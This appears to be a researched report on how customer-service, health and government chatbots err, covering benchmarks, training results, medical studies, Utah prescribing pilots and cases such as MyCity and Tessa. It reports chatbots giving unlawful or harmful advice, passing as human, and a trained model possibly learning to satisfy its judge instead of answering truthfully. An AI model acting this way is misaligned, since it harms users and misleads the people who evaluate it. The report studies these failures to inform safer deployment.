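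The letter counts an answer as a hallucination if it seems realistic but is incomplete, lacks important information or is irrelevant to the context. Under this definition, an answer that tells the overcharged customer she can dispute the payment but omits the 60-day limit could be a hallucination, even though every word is true.

In March 2026, four Hong Kong regulators wrote to banks, securities firms, insurers and pension trustees about an expanded sandbox for generative AI, a supervised setting for trying out new systems. The *Joint Circular on the Expansion of Generative Artificial Intelligence Sandbox* (2026) does not specify when the early stage ends or how many errors are acceptable. A bank still has to work out for itself how often its chatbot errs and which errors it can tolerate.

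### OLABENCH

ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, has built a benchmark that separates some of these errors. *Benchmarking and Learning Real-World Customer Service Dialogue* (Gao, Shen and colleagues, 2025) presents the benchmark, OLABENCH, which is made from real customer-service conversations and divided into three subsets.

The core subset has 3,000 cases. In 768 of them the model answers from retrieved question-and-answer pairs, in 952 it handles one step of a fixed workflow, and in 1,280 it chooses which tools to use. A language model scores the replies from 1 to 5 for dialogue quality (including empathy and natural phrasing), compliance with the service policy and use of tools. The benchmark also records how long each reply takes.

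The other two subsets have 1,000 cases each and cover business risks and hallucinations:

| Subset | Type of error | Cases | What the reply does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | Admitting liability | 618 | Implies that the platform is at fault or legally responsible |
| Risk | Misstating its role | 228 | Claims a false identity or authority it does not have |
| Risk | Overcommitting | 138 | Promises a result, date or exception that the platform cannot guarantee |
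| Risk | Disparagement | 16 | Insults or defames a person or merchant |
| Hallucination | Factual | 481 | States something false or made up |
| Hallucination | Misuse of retrieved results | 321 | Misapplies a passage or adds details that it does not support |
| Hallucination | Relevance | 144 | Sounds plausible but misses what the user needs |
| Hallucination | Logical inconsistency | 54 | Reasons smoothly but contradicts how the business works |

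A bank could not adopt the risk categories unchanged, because they protect the company first. "We charged you twice" admits liability, but it may be true, and a bank that trained its chatbot never to write such a sentence could obstruct valid disputes. Wrong fees and deadlines would count as hallucinations, and the benchmark does not separate expensive mistakes from trivial ones.

OpenAI's GPT-5.2 hallucinated in 16.5% of cases and showed a critical business risk in 40.6%. For Google's Gemini 3 Pro, the rates were 20.1% and 32.7%. The other general models hallucinated more often, up to 34.7% for DeepSeek-R1, and Qwen3-Max had the highest rate of critical business risk, at 53.5%. OpenAI and Google have since released newer models, which the paper does not cover.

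For the risk and hallucination subsets, ByteDance's experts reviewed past sessions that contained potential safety problems and labelled what had gone wrong. This selection biases the scores, so they are not live error rates and are better suited to comparing models than to predicting how many customers will get a false answer.

Even the comparison has limits, because another language model classifies answers as hallucinations. This judge's labels matched human labels in 82.6% of 5,000 cases, compared with 91.7% for the judge of business risk. If the hallucination judge misclassified sound answers and hallucinations at the same rate, a model that never hallucinated would still score 17.4%. GPT-5.2 scored lower than that, so the judge probably makes one kind of mistake more often than the other. Gao and colleagues do not report how often it misses a hallucination or flags a sound answer. A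 gap of three or four points between two models may therefore be due to the judge's errors.

### Better service, more false answers

Gao and colleagues then tried to train a better service model with a method called OLAMIND. Their results show that a chatbot can become much more pleasant to deal with while its answers become less accurate.

They started with a commercial model that they call Model-B. In the first stage, called Cold-Start, they collected conversations handled by human agents with high resolution rates and five-star ratings, and used DeepSeek-R1 to reconstruct the reasoning behind the agents' replies. Other models wrote new replies that followed this reasoning, and they trained Model-B to imitate the best of these replies.

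In Stage 1, the model generated many different replies and received rewards for good service, but no penalty for hallucinations or business risks. The researchers used the best results to train a fresh copy, called Re-Cold-Start. Stage 2 added penalties for both, with hallucination weighted three times as heavily as risk.

| Stage of Model-B | Dialogue quality (1–5) | Business risk | Hallucination | Overall score |
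|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.28 | 31.1% | 23.7% | 67.04 |
| Cold-Start | 3.81 | 11.1% | 43.9% | 71.08 |
| Stage 1 | 4.25 | 13.6% | 38.1% | 79.66 |
| Re-Cold-Start | 3.85 | 16.6% | 38.6% | 74.24 |
| Stage 2 | 4.03 | 8.7% | 19.7% | 83.64 |

Imitating expert service almost doubled the hallucination rate, from 23.7% to 43.9%. The overall score still rose because it is an unweighted average of five measures, only one of which is hallucination. Anyone choosing by that score alone would have picked the model with more false answers.

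A likely reason is that human experts sound sure of themselves because they can look things up. A model that learns the same confident, specific style without access to the same facts has to make up details. In one example, a user asked about a missing "Gold Coins" section in the app. The Stage 1 model invented a system policy to explain it and guaranteed that its workarounds would succeed. The Stage 2 model attributed the change to optimisation tests and made no guarantees.

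Two smaller open models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, also hallucinated more after Cold-Start and far less after Stage 2. Training Model-B only on the human agents' actual replies raised hallucination to just 28.1%, but it raised business risk to 39.5% and did not improve dialogue quality.

The penalty for hallucination seems to account for much of the reduction in hallucination. When the researchers left it out of Stage 2, the hallucination rate was 27.7% according to the paper's text and 32.7% according to its table, both well above the 19.7% achieved with the penalty. The figure in the text is probably a slip, because the overall score in the same row of the table works out only with 32.7%.

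Stage 2 still hallucinated slightly more often than GPT-5.2, and its lead in the overall score came from the other four measures. Its true hallucination rate may also be higher than measured, because the judge that scored the final model for hallucination had also supplied the penalty during training. The model may have learned to satisfy the judge without making its answers truer. Similarly, Model-B scored dialogue quality, policy compliance and use of tools, so it was rating a version of itself. The researchers checked the judges against human ratings to limit this problem, but it can persist when a judge disagrees with people in one case out of six.

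### Results with live users

ByteDance also tested the new models on real users, randomly assigning them to either a new model or its existing one. In community support, over 14,100 sessions, the Stage 2 model raised the share of sessions that users marked as resolved by 28.92% and cut the share sent to human staff by 6.08%. In livestream support, over 8,800 sessions, the resolved share rose by 18.42% and the share sent to human staff fell by 7.12%. It is unclear from the paper whether these are relative changes or percentage points.

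Although the Cold-Start model had a 43.9% hallucination rate on the benchmark, it also beat the existing model, raising resolved sessions by 11.79% in community support and 8.10% in livestreams. Users can judge whether a reply is friendly and seems to settle the matter, but they often can't tell whether it is true. The bank customer who read that her dispute was open would probably have marked the session as resolved. A deployer who relies on resolution rates and star ratings could therefore miss the errors that harm customers most.

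Stage 2 replies also passed for human more often than Cold-Start replies, in 60.5% of tests compared with 47.5%. Gao and colleagues count this as a gain, but it is a doubtful one for a bank that has to tell customers they are talking to AI. Some of Cursor's customers were angry because the company had not told them that "Sam" was an AI.

After launch, ByteDance's staff checked a sample of live conversations every day. They found critical business risks in fewer than 0.05% of them and hallucinations in fewer than 10%. On a video platform, many of the hallucinations may concern a missing button or a coin balance. If a bank's chatbot hallucinated at a similar rate when customers asked about disputes, it could mislead nearly one in ten of them about their money.

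## Judging the risk in online medicine

A health service's chatbot can give general health information, advise a patient how urgently to seek care, handle administration such as appointments, or prescribe medicine. It may do several of these in a single conversation, but the consequences of a false answer and the people who could catch it differ from task to task.

| Job | What the chatbot might write | What can follow | Who could catch it |
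|---|---|---|---|
| General information | "Adults never need a measles vaccine" | Someone stays unprotected | A doctor or pharmacist, if the subject comes up |
| Urgency | "This can wait until Monday" | An emergency goes untreated over the weekend | Often nobody |
| Administration | "You can eat before your operation" | The clinic has to postpone the operation | Staff, when the patient arrives |
| Prescribing | Approves a drug that reacts badly with another | The patient is injured | A reviewing physician or the pharmacist |

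Prescribing has the most checks, though it sounds like the most dangerous job. At least a pharmacist normally handles the prescription before the patient gets the drug. Advice on how urgently a patient needs care has the fewest checks. If a chatbot wrongly tells a patient to wait, she doesn't see the staff who would have noticed the mistake. Sending too many people to hospital is safer for each of them but takes up staff time that other patients need. Messages about self-harm can arrive during any of these jobs and need separate screening.

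A chatbot can harm a patient by stating something false. It can also cause harm by giving a reasonable answer to what the patient described, if the patient left out a symptom and the chatbot did not ask about it.

### False statements about health

*Healthy LLMs?* (Harris, Grayson and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models know official health advice. Researchers at the UK Health Security Agency used a language model to write questions from 687 government guidance documents on subjects from vaccination to radiation. Their benchmark, PubHealthBench, has 8,090 multiple-choice questions, each with one correct answer and six wrong ones.

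Among 24 models tested without search tools, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, GPT-4.1 and o1 scored over 90%. Five people who were not public health specialists scored 88% with a search engine and about two minutes per question. The highest possible score is about 97%, because some questions have two defensible answers.

The researchers then took 760 questions that experts had reviewed, removed the answer options and asked the models to reply in their own words, as a chatbot would. No model scored above 75%. A model given seven options only has to recognise the right advice, so the drop fits the argument by Kalai and colleagues that judging whether a statement is valid is easier than writing a valid one.

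The free-form scores are less certain because another language model, GPT-4o-mini, judged the answers against the guidance, and some questions may have become ambiguous without their answer options. All the models are now old, and a health service would normally give its chatbot the guidance instead of relying on the model's memory. But a vendor that advertises a high score on a medical exam is probably quoting multiple-choice results, which can make a model look much safer than it is in conversation.

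Patients can also introduce the false statement themselves, for example by misremembering the name of a test. In 2025, Omar and colleagues at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai published a study in *Communications Medicine* on how models handle such mistakes. They wrote 300 short medical cases, each containing one invented laboratory test, physical sign or disease. The six models hallucinated, meaning they accepted the invented detail and elaborated on it, in 50% to 82% of cases. An instruction warning the models about unreliable details reduced the average rate from 66% to 44%. For GPT-4o, the best of the six, the rate fell from 53% to 23%.

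The cases are written like a doctor's notes, and newer models may be better at spotting made-up details. Staff at an organisation that deploys a chatbot can easily repeat the test by adding a non-existent drug to some ordinary patient questions and checking whether the chatbot explains its side effects.

Retrieval reduces false statements but does not eliminate them. *Unveiling the Potential of Large Language Models in Transforming Chronic Disease Management*, a review of earlier studies, describes Aeyeconsult, a system that answers from retrieved sources. It was more reliable than general-purpose models such as ChatGPT, but some of its answers were still missing or contradictory. The review traces such failures to the model, the search and the step that combines several sources.

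### Symptoms the patient leaves out

Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that she has had a bad headache since lunch. She does not mention that it began within seconds or that her neck is stiff, because she does not know these details matter. The chatbot suggests rest and a painkiller. This is sensible advice for most headaches, and the health service's guidance may fully support it. A guardrail that compares the answer with the guidance would not block it. But a sudden headache with a stiff neck can be a sign of bleeding around the brain, so she needs an ambulance.

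The best evidence on this problem comes from *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026). Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about common conditions and agreed on how urgently each patient needed care, on a five-point scale from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors, who had not seen those answers, listed the conditions that might explain each case.

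The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups used a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The control group could use whatever they normally would at home, which was mostly a search engine or a trusted site such as the NHS website. Participants read a scenario as if it were happening to them, then chose a level of care and named the conditions they had considered. Each group gave 600 responses.

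The models also worked through the full scenarios without a human participant:

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model names one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant's final answer includes one | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone chooses the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
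| Participant chooses the right level of care | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

The top three rows show that information was lost at two points. Models that named a relevant condition over 90% of the time did so much less often when they relied on a participant's description. When a model named one, many participants still left it out of their final answer. The models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, about a third of them relevant, and participants were barely better than chance at picking the relevant ones.

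The odds of naming conditions correctly were 1.76 times as high in the control group as among participants who used a model. The groups did not differ significantly in choosing the level of care. Only 43% of all responses were right, and every group tended to underestimate how serious the problem was.

Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the participant's opening message gave only part of the necessary information, and in nine of those, no further symptoms came up. The models also made mistakes. Two participants described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words. One received the correct advice to seek emergency care, but the other was told to lie down in a dark room. In another conversation, the model gave Australia's emergency number, although all the participants lived in the UK.

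Command R+ could search the internet before answering, yet its users did no better than users of the other models. A search can find facts about headaches, but not whether this patient has a stiff neck, so the chatbot has to ask. Nurses on telephone advice lines commonly work through fixed questions about warning signs before they recommend anything, and a deployer can require a chatbot to do the same. The chatbot's questions should be open-ended, or at least complete. Several participants asked narrow questions, such as whether stress might be the cause, which left the model little room to raise anything else.

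The study also casts doubt on two common ways of testing a medical chatbot, which are to give it exam questions and to have a language model play the patient. In several cases a model scored over 80% on exam questions about a condition, while people using it for the matching scenario scored below 20%. Simulated patients played by GPT-4o named a relevant condition in 60.7% of conversations, far more often than the real participants did. Their results on each scenario also did not predict which conditions real people would miss. A health service therefore needs to test its chatbot with members of the public before launch.

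Nobody in the study was ill, and someone with real pain might describe it more fully or less clearly. The conversations took place in autumn 2024, with models several generations older than the current ones. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to know more medicine but think it is unclear whether patients will benefit.

A test published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026 suggests that newer systems still had difficulty advising people how urgently they needed care. Ramaswamy and colleagues gave 60 cases written by clinicians to ChatGPT Health, a consumer service that OpenAI had launched in January. It recognised textbook emergencies such as strokes, but it recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of the emergency cases. The researchers wrote the messages themselves, so the errors were not caused by patients leaving out information. OpenAI has since released stronger models, so the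 figure should not be read as today's error rate, but it is a reason to test urgency advice thoroughly.

### Tessa

Accurate advice can also be harmful to the people a service exists to help. In 2023 the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), a US charity, decided to close its telephone helpline while continuing to offer a chatbot called Tessa. That May, Sharon Maxwell, an activist who had recovered from an eating disorder, tried Tessa and published its advice to lose one to two pounds a week by eating 500 to 1,000 fewer calories a day than she burned. This is standard advice for people who want to lose weight, but it can be dangerous for someone with an eating disorder. NEDA took Tessa offline within days.

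Researchers designed Tessa as a scripted program to help prevent eating disorders and tested it in a randomised trial with 700 women. Cass, the company that ran it, later added a feature that generated answers. NEDA said it had not known about the change. The trial therefore did not test the version that users later received.

To guard against untested changes, a deployer can use a contract that requires the vendor to announce every change to the model or its features and allow time for new tests. Tessa, an eating disorder charity's chatbot, gave weight-loss advice without taking into account that nearly everyone using it probably had an eating disorder or was worried about one. A health chatbot therefore also needs a list of advice that is harmful to its particular users, even when the advice is correct.

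Utah law later distinguished between scripted and generated answers. Its rules for mental health chatbots do not apply to technology that provides only scripted output, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Overview of Utah's 2025 Enacted AI Legislation* (2025). Tessa as first designed would probably have been exempt, but the later version might not have been.

### Where information becomes a medical device

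Whether medical device law applies to a product depends mostly on what the product is intended to do. In the United States, software can be a device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes software for clinic administration and software for encouraging a healthy lifestyle. It also excludes some software that advises health professionals, provided they can check the basis of the advice for themselves. That exception does not cover advice to patients.

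The European Union's Medical Device Regulation puts software intended to inform decisions about diagnosis or treatment in class IIa or higher. An outside body normally has to assess such a product before it goes on sale.

Appointment booking and most general health pages therefore fall outside these rules. A statement such as "chest pain can be a sign of a heart attack, so call an ambulance" is general information. If the chatbot writes "from what you describe, this is probably a pulled muscle", it is assessing one person's symptoms, and the product may count as a medical device. Prescribing goes further and also comes under the laws on who may practise medicine.

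A scripted website does not move from general information to diagnosis because staff choose every sentence. A language model can do so halfway through a conversation if a patient reads the general information and then asks, "So what do I have?" A notice saying that the chatbot does not give medical advice is unlikely to settle whether it offers information or diagnosis if the company advertises it as a way to find out what is wrong. A health service that wants to offer only information has to test whether patients can get the chatbot to give a diagnosis.

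### Staged oversight in Utah

Utah has gone further than most places by letting AI systems take part in prescribing. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can agree with a licensing authority to relax a state rule for one company for up to 12 months, with up to two extensions. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, it is generally less willing to allow a test the more harm a wrong answer would do and the harder that harm is to undo.

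Nolla Health's pilot applies this principle to acne. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that adults in Utah can get a first prescription for an acne cream or gel without visiting a doctor, and that the pilot runs until 5 October 2027. The system uses photographs of the patient's face and structured medical information to select from pre-approved treatments, so it cannot make up a new one. It may not prescribe tablets, and it must block or escalate severe cases, patients under 18, and anyone who is pregnant or breastfeeding.

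Physicians check less as the pilot advances, but there are two versions of the schedule:

| Stage | ASCO AI in Oncology on Nolla | Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy on pilots that start new treatments |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | For 100 patients, a physician approves each prescription in advance | Two independent physicians approve each prescription in advance |
| 2 | For 500 patients, a physician reviews prescriptions daily after the system issues them | Physicians review prescriptions weekly after the system issues them |
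| 3 | A physician reviews a sample every week | Auditors check at least 10% every month, and every case with an adverse event or disagreement |

From the second stage on, a patient may already be using the wrong treatment when a physician finds the mistake, so it matters whether review is daily or weekly. A delay of a few days will seldom do lasting damage with an acne cream but could be far too long with a heart drug.

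Under the state's version, a company advances only if physicians agree with the system in at least 95% of cases and the system has missed none of the conditions that should stop a prescription. Nolla reports over 96% agreement with its recommendations in real cases. Agreement is only a rough measure of safety, since a hurried physician can approve a mistake, and a disagreement may concern anything from the strength of a cream to a pregnancy. The requirement that the system miss no condition that should stop a prescription directly addresses serious cases like pregnancy.

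Several other terms would suit any health chatbot. Patients can ask for a free consultation with a physician at any time. Companies must report a severe adverse event to the state within 24 hours, and the system then returns to full physician review. The office requires companies to treat an escalation as a success and writes its agreements so that companies gain nothing by escalating less. Many customer service departments instead reward a chatbot for keeping people away from staff.

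Responsibility is clearer than in the court cases about shops and airlines. Each prescription goes out under a named physician's licence. Nolla must have suitable insurance or cover the risk itself, and the Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars it from disclaiming liability for medical harm in its terms of service.

### What the refill pilot has found

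Nolla's pilot is too new to have results, but an older pilot has published some. In that pilot, a company called Doctronic has used AI since January 2026 to renew existing prescriptions for chronic conditions. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reports that the system covers 190 medications, excluding drugs for pain and ADHD. The system has to ask about side effects, allergies and other medicines before it recommends a renewal.

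Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. TechTarget reports that the AI passed the other 28% to a physician. In about six of every 100 cases, then, the AI would have renewed a prescription and the physician disagreed. The sample was small, and the physicians who supplied the data worked for Doctronic. The 91% agreement rate would also fall short of the 95% that Utah asks of companies starting new treatments.

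Doctronic itself rated the early disagreements on a published scale of medical risk, and the ratings ranged from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk", according to the state's status report after about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Neither the company nor the public had reported a serious incident to the state by then. However, a physician was still approving every renewal, so the absence of reported incidents doesn't show that the AI would be safe alone. Outside testers who tried to manipulate the system also found weaknesses, though the state thought its safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely.

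In April, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter asking for the pilot to stop immediately. Officials refused in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) because physicians were still reviewing every decision. That was a fair answer for the first phase, but it did not address the board's worry about what would happen once the review ended.

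The state has since tightened one of the conditions for ending it. Originally, Doctronic could apply to move on after 250 prescriptions in total, little more than one for each medication on its list. Now it needs 250 for each group of medications. The state also removed two drugs from the list, including flecainide, a heart medicine that can cause dangerous heart rhythms.

Federal law is a separate problem. The Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported in July that the Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices, had signalled that it did not plan to intervene in the refill programme. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state cannot waive federal requirements, and asked whether Nolla's system is a device that needs the agency's permission. Even if the agency tolerates refills, it might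 object to software that examines a patient's face and chooses a new treatment.

### Where care is scarce

The case for these systems is strongest for patients who would otherwise get no care. Nolla claims that about one in three Americans live in areas with too little health care. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) gives the starting price of Nolla's service as $4.99 a month. Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* reports that Michelle Mello, a professor of law and health policy, thinks the refill pilot deserves thoughtful consideration, given the shortage of providers in rural areas. Someone who runs out of blood pressure tablets and has to wait three weeks for an appointment is also at risk, so a higher error rate than a physician's may be acceptable when the alternative is that wait.

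This argument is stronger for prescription renewals than for advice on how urgently a patient needs care. In a renewal, a physician has already chosen the drug, and the system can check the request against a fixed list of questions. Advice on urgency doesn't start from a physician's decision. Such advice is more valuable where care is scarce, but mistakes are also more dangerous there, because the nearest hospital may be hours away and there may be no local nurse to notice that the patient is getting worse.

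A chatbot should also be compared with what patients would really use without it. In the study by Bean and colleagues, people who used a language model did no better than people who used whatever they normally would, often the NHS website. A chatbot might compare more favourably where no trustworthy health site exists in the patient's language, although the study did not test this. Utah has heard from people who liked that they could use Doctronic in several languages and at any hour. At the time of its status report, the state did not yet have robust evidence that the pilot had improved patients' health or access to care.

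## Judging the risk in government services

Someone who wants to know whether she qualifies for a state benefit usually has only one place to apply, whereas a patient who doubts an answer can ask another doctor and a bank's customer can move to another bank. The government writes the rules, explains them on its website and decides her claim, so she has little reason to doubt an answer from its chatbot.

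Many of the rules depend on personal circumstances. Help with childcare, for example, may depend on the child's age and the household's income. A chatbot can explain these conditions from a public web page, but to tell a parent whether she meets them, it needs every relevant fact about her. It often has no access to her file, and it may not be allowed to ask her for the facts. In *CRA's online chat services*, the Canada Revenue Agency tells users not to share personal information with the tax chatbot, even when they have signed in.

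The harm from a mistake about eligibility depends on its direction. If a chatbot wrongly tells a parent that she qualifies, she applies and the office turns her down. She has wasted some time, but she learns that she is ineligible. If it wrongly tells her that she does not qualify, she never applies. No official makes a decision, so she has nothing to appeal, and the office has no record of the mistake. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) found that 65,369 of the 140,760 applications sent through the city's childcare portal came from people who were ineligible. The city can count them because they applied, but it has no such record of eligible parents who gave up beforehand.

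A deployer can reduce this risk by having the chatbot follow any "no" with the conditions and a link to the application form or an official eligibility check, so that the parent can still get a proper decision. Tests before launch should count wrongful refusals separately from other errors.

A person who loses money may also find it harder to recover it from a government than from a company. Moffatt recovered his loss from Air Canada, but the Canadian radio station CJME reported a tax lawyer's view that people who file their income taxes incorrectly after bad advice from the tax agency's call centre have no legal recourse. The lawyer was talking about human staff, but the agency's chatbot notice also has people use its information "at your own risk", so a taxpayer misled by the chatbot might recover nothing.

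### New York's MyCity chatbot

New York City launched a chatbot for business owners in October 2023 as part of a website called MyCity. It ran on Microsoft's AI service, and the city promised "trusted information from more than 2,000 NYC Business web pages". In March 2024, journalists at The Markup and THE CITY, two non-profit newsrooms, reported that it was telling businesses to break the law. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active Despite Widespread Evidence* (2024) gives these examples:

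- The chatbot told employers that they could take their workers' tips, which is illegal.
- It told businesses that they could refuse cash, although the city had passed a law against this in 2020.
- It told landlords that they could reject tenants who pay with housing vouchers, which they may do only in rare circumstances.

Quartz quotes the chatbot's unambiguous answer on housing as "No, landlords are not required to accept tenants on rental assistance." The city's website stated that discriminating against these tenants had been illegal since 2008, with some exceptions. It is unclear whether that page was among the 2,000 that the chatbot was supposed to use.

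In a shop or a bank, the person who reads the false answer is usually the one who loses money. Here the employer or landlord read it, but the waiter or tenant would have lost money without ever seeing the conversation, so user complaints are a poor way to find such errors. The business owner could also get in trouble with the city for following advice from the city's own website.

The answers also changed from one attempt to the next. A tenants' lawyer asked whether New Yorkers can withhold rent if their landlord doesn't make repairs, and the chatbot told him they could not. The Markup asked it the same question twice, word for word, and both replies were very different from the one he got. The city may have been changing the system at the time, but random variation can have the same effect, so a tester should ask each important question several times.

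Before the investigation, a note on the page warned that the chatbot "may occasionally produce incorrect, harmful or biased content". The city then called it "a beta product" and told users to double-check its information and not to treat its responses as legal or professional advice. When The Markup asked the chatbot whether it could be used for professional business advice, it said yes. This probably happened because the warning was on the web page but not in the model's input. A deployer can avoid this contradiction by also putting the warning in the system prompt.

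Brooklyn Eagle's *NYC’s AI chatbot was caught telling businesses to break the law* (2024) reports that Mayor Eric Adams kept the chatbot online while admitting that its answers were "wrong in some areas". His chief adviser compared it to the early days of MapQuest, an online map service that improved with time. Drivers soon notice when a map is wrong, but a landlord who turns away a tenant on the chatbot's advice may not learn of the mistake until somebody complains, after the tenant has lost the flat.

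The city improved some answers. According to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot*, the city also appeared to limit the kinds of question the chatbot would answer, and visitors eventually had to accept its limitations before using it. But in March 2025, the city extended the chatbot from business matters to government services in general. In December 2025, more than two years after the launch, the New York City Comptroller found that the chatbot was still in beta and did not consistently give accurate answers.

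Zohran Mamdani, who became mayor in January 2026, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and put its cost at around half a million dollars. By 4 February the city had taken it down, with a message that the "beta test has ended". The journalists chose their questions to look for problems, so their results do not show how often the chatbot was wrong. But the city left it running for almost two years after they showed that it gave unlawful advice, and then closed it while looking for budget savings. An office can avoid such a delay by deciding before launch which errors will take a chatbot offline.

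### Which Charlie the auditors tested

The Canada Revenue Agency, which collects taxes and pays some benefits, introduced a chatbot called Charlie in 2020. *Canada Revenue Agency Contact Centres*, an audit of the agency's call centres published by the Office of the Auditor General of Canada in October 2025, also covered Charlie. Auditors asked it six questions, two each about individual taxes, benefits and business taxes. Charlie answered two of the six accurately, while other AI tools that anyone can use on the web answered five.

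Escoto, reporting for CJME, describes the version of Charlie that the auditors tested as rule-based, and The Anchor reports that it replied from predetermined scripts rather than writing its own answers. In March 2025, the agency began offering a separate beta chatbot built on a language model. *The CRA spent $18M on 'Charlie,' a new tax information chatbot* (Nardi, 2025) covers both versions, but the headline's claim that the "new" chatbot is wrong most of the time comes from the audit of the old one.

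A gap in Charlie's material explains part of its poor score. In openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #10 for Public Accounts*, Auditor General Karen Hogan told members of parliament that Charlie contained only general information about personal income tax, so it struggled with questions about business taxes. The audit report does not make clear whether Charlie's four failures were false statements or replies that missed the question. For someone with a tax deadline, a reply that misses the question is normally safer than a false one, because she knows she still needs an answer.

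Six questions are also too few to establish a precise error rate of 66%. The agency had at one stage measured Charlie's accuracy at 70%, and a chatbot that accurate would get two or fewer out of six questions right in about one of every 14 such tests. The audit is still good evidence that Charlie had serious gaps.

People who didn't use Charlie could phone the agency, and the audit tested that too. Auditors made 167 calls with general questions between February and May 2025 and also reviewed a sample of recorded calls from the public:

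| General questions about | Accurate, test calls | Complete, test calls | Accurate, recorded calls | Complete, recorded calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual taxes | 17% | 17% | 50% | 38% |
| Benefits | 56% | 33% | 89% | 89% |
| Business taxes | 54% | 31% | 80% | 80% |

The auditors' own questions may have been harder than those callers usually ask, but the agency's staff were still a weak alternative for general questions about individual taxes. They did much better when they could look at a caller's file, and in the recorded calls 93% of their answers to account-specific questions about individual taxes were accurate. Charlie could not answer such questions. This suggests using a chatbot for general rules and keeping staff free for individual cases.

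The Anchor quotes a warning from Anatoliy Gruzd, who holds a Canadian research chair in privacy technologies, that AI will repeat or amplify the errors of human agents. That would be a serious problem for a chatbot trained on those agents' calls. The agency's new chatbot uses government web pages instead, so its accuracy depends more on those pages.

An agency's own checks can overstate the quality of its answers. The agency's evaluators rated every business-tax call in one sample as accurate and complete, but when the auditors reviewed the same evaluations, they found 90% of the calls accurate and only 50% complete. The auditors also found that when an evaluator noticed a mistake, nobody corrected the information the caller had received.

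### The generative upgrade

In November 2025 the Canada Revenue Agency expanded its generative chatbot. The agency's *Standing Committee on Public Accounts (PACP)* (2025) sets out the plan to increase the chatbot's material from 6,000 web pages to more than 18,000. The agency's *CRA responsiveness doubled as the 100-Day Service Improvement Plan reaches completion* (2025) confirms the wider range, which includes complex questions from businesses about tax credits and compliance. The expansion filled the gap that Hogan had described.

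Nardi reports that tests before the release suggested an accuracy of "approximately 90%". The agency told parliament that it could not determine exactly how many live answers were correct without reviewing every transcript. An exact count would require that, but a random sample would give a useful estimate. The US tax agency has a similar problem. Its inspector general found the data on its chatbots' performance unreliable, Bramwell (2026) reports in *Are IRS Chatbots Really Helping Taxpayers?*

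The Canada Revenue Agency's *Canadians experience improved service delivery and responsiveness from the CRA* (2026) reports 445,000 chat sessions between 23 February and 30 April 2026. The agency says users found answers to more than 657,000 questions in these sessions, but it gives no accuracy figure, so it may have counted every question as answered. If live accuracy was also 90%, about 65,000 of the answers were wrong.

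If the chatbot gave people a wrong deadline, the agency could not write to all of them. According to its privacy notice, it does not store users' personal information or chat history and keeps their questions only temporarily, which is good for privacy. It could still publish a correction on the pages where the chatbot appears.

### When the government's own page is wrong

Another part of the Canadian government has published much more about its chatbot's errors. The Canada.ca Experience Office (2025) ran three trials of AI Answers, a chatbot that uses OpenAI's GPT-4.1. For each question, the system searches government websites and downloads the relevant pages, so it does not rely on old copies. Users asked 7,851 questions in all. Experts scored samples with some help from AI, and accuracy was 94% in the first trial, 95% in the second and 96.7% in the third.

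In the second trial, 95% of answers counted as accurate, but only 80.5% were both fully correct and useful. Answers to follow-up questions were slightly more likely to contain errors. Some users also did not scroll down far enough to see that the chatbot had asked them a question. When a rule depends on a person's circumstances, someone who misses that question may take a provisional answer as final.

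The trials also revealed mistakes in the government's own pages. The department responsible for employment insurance found outdated instructions on how to submit forms, and other staff found missing content and unclear wording. A chatbot can copy an outdated instruction and produce an answer that is grounded in the page but wrong. A scoring system that compares the answer only with the page will mark it correct, so at least some reviewers must know the rule itself.

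### GOV.UK Chat

Britain's Government Digital Service (GDS), which runs the GOV.UK website, tested its chatbot in two public pilots before making it widely available. In the first, 10,136 people asked 23,838 questions on the web. In the second, 641 people asked 2,670 questions in the GOV.UK app over four weeks. GDS's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest benchmark to 90% in the latest. GDS credits its data scientists and better underlying models. The current version uses Anthropic's Claude.

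Subject experts and automated tools assessed the answers. They rated an answer as accurate only if it met all the standards that GDS applies to published content, which is stricter than checking for false statements. GDS explains that an "inaccurate" answer often covered some parts of the question and left out others, so not all of the 10% that failed were hallucinations in the usual sense. GDS does not give the proportion that were.

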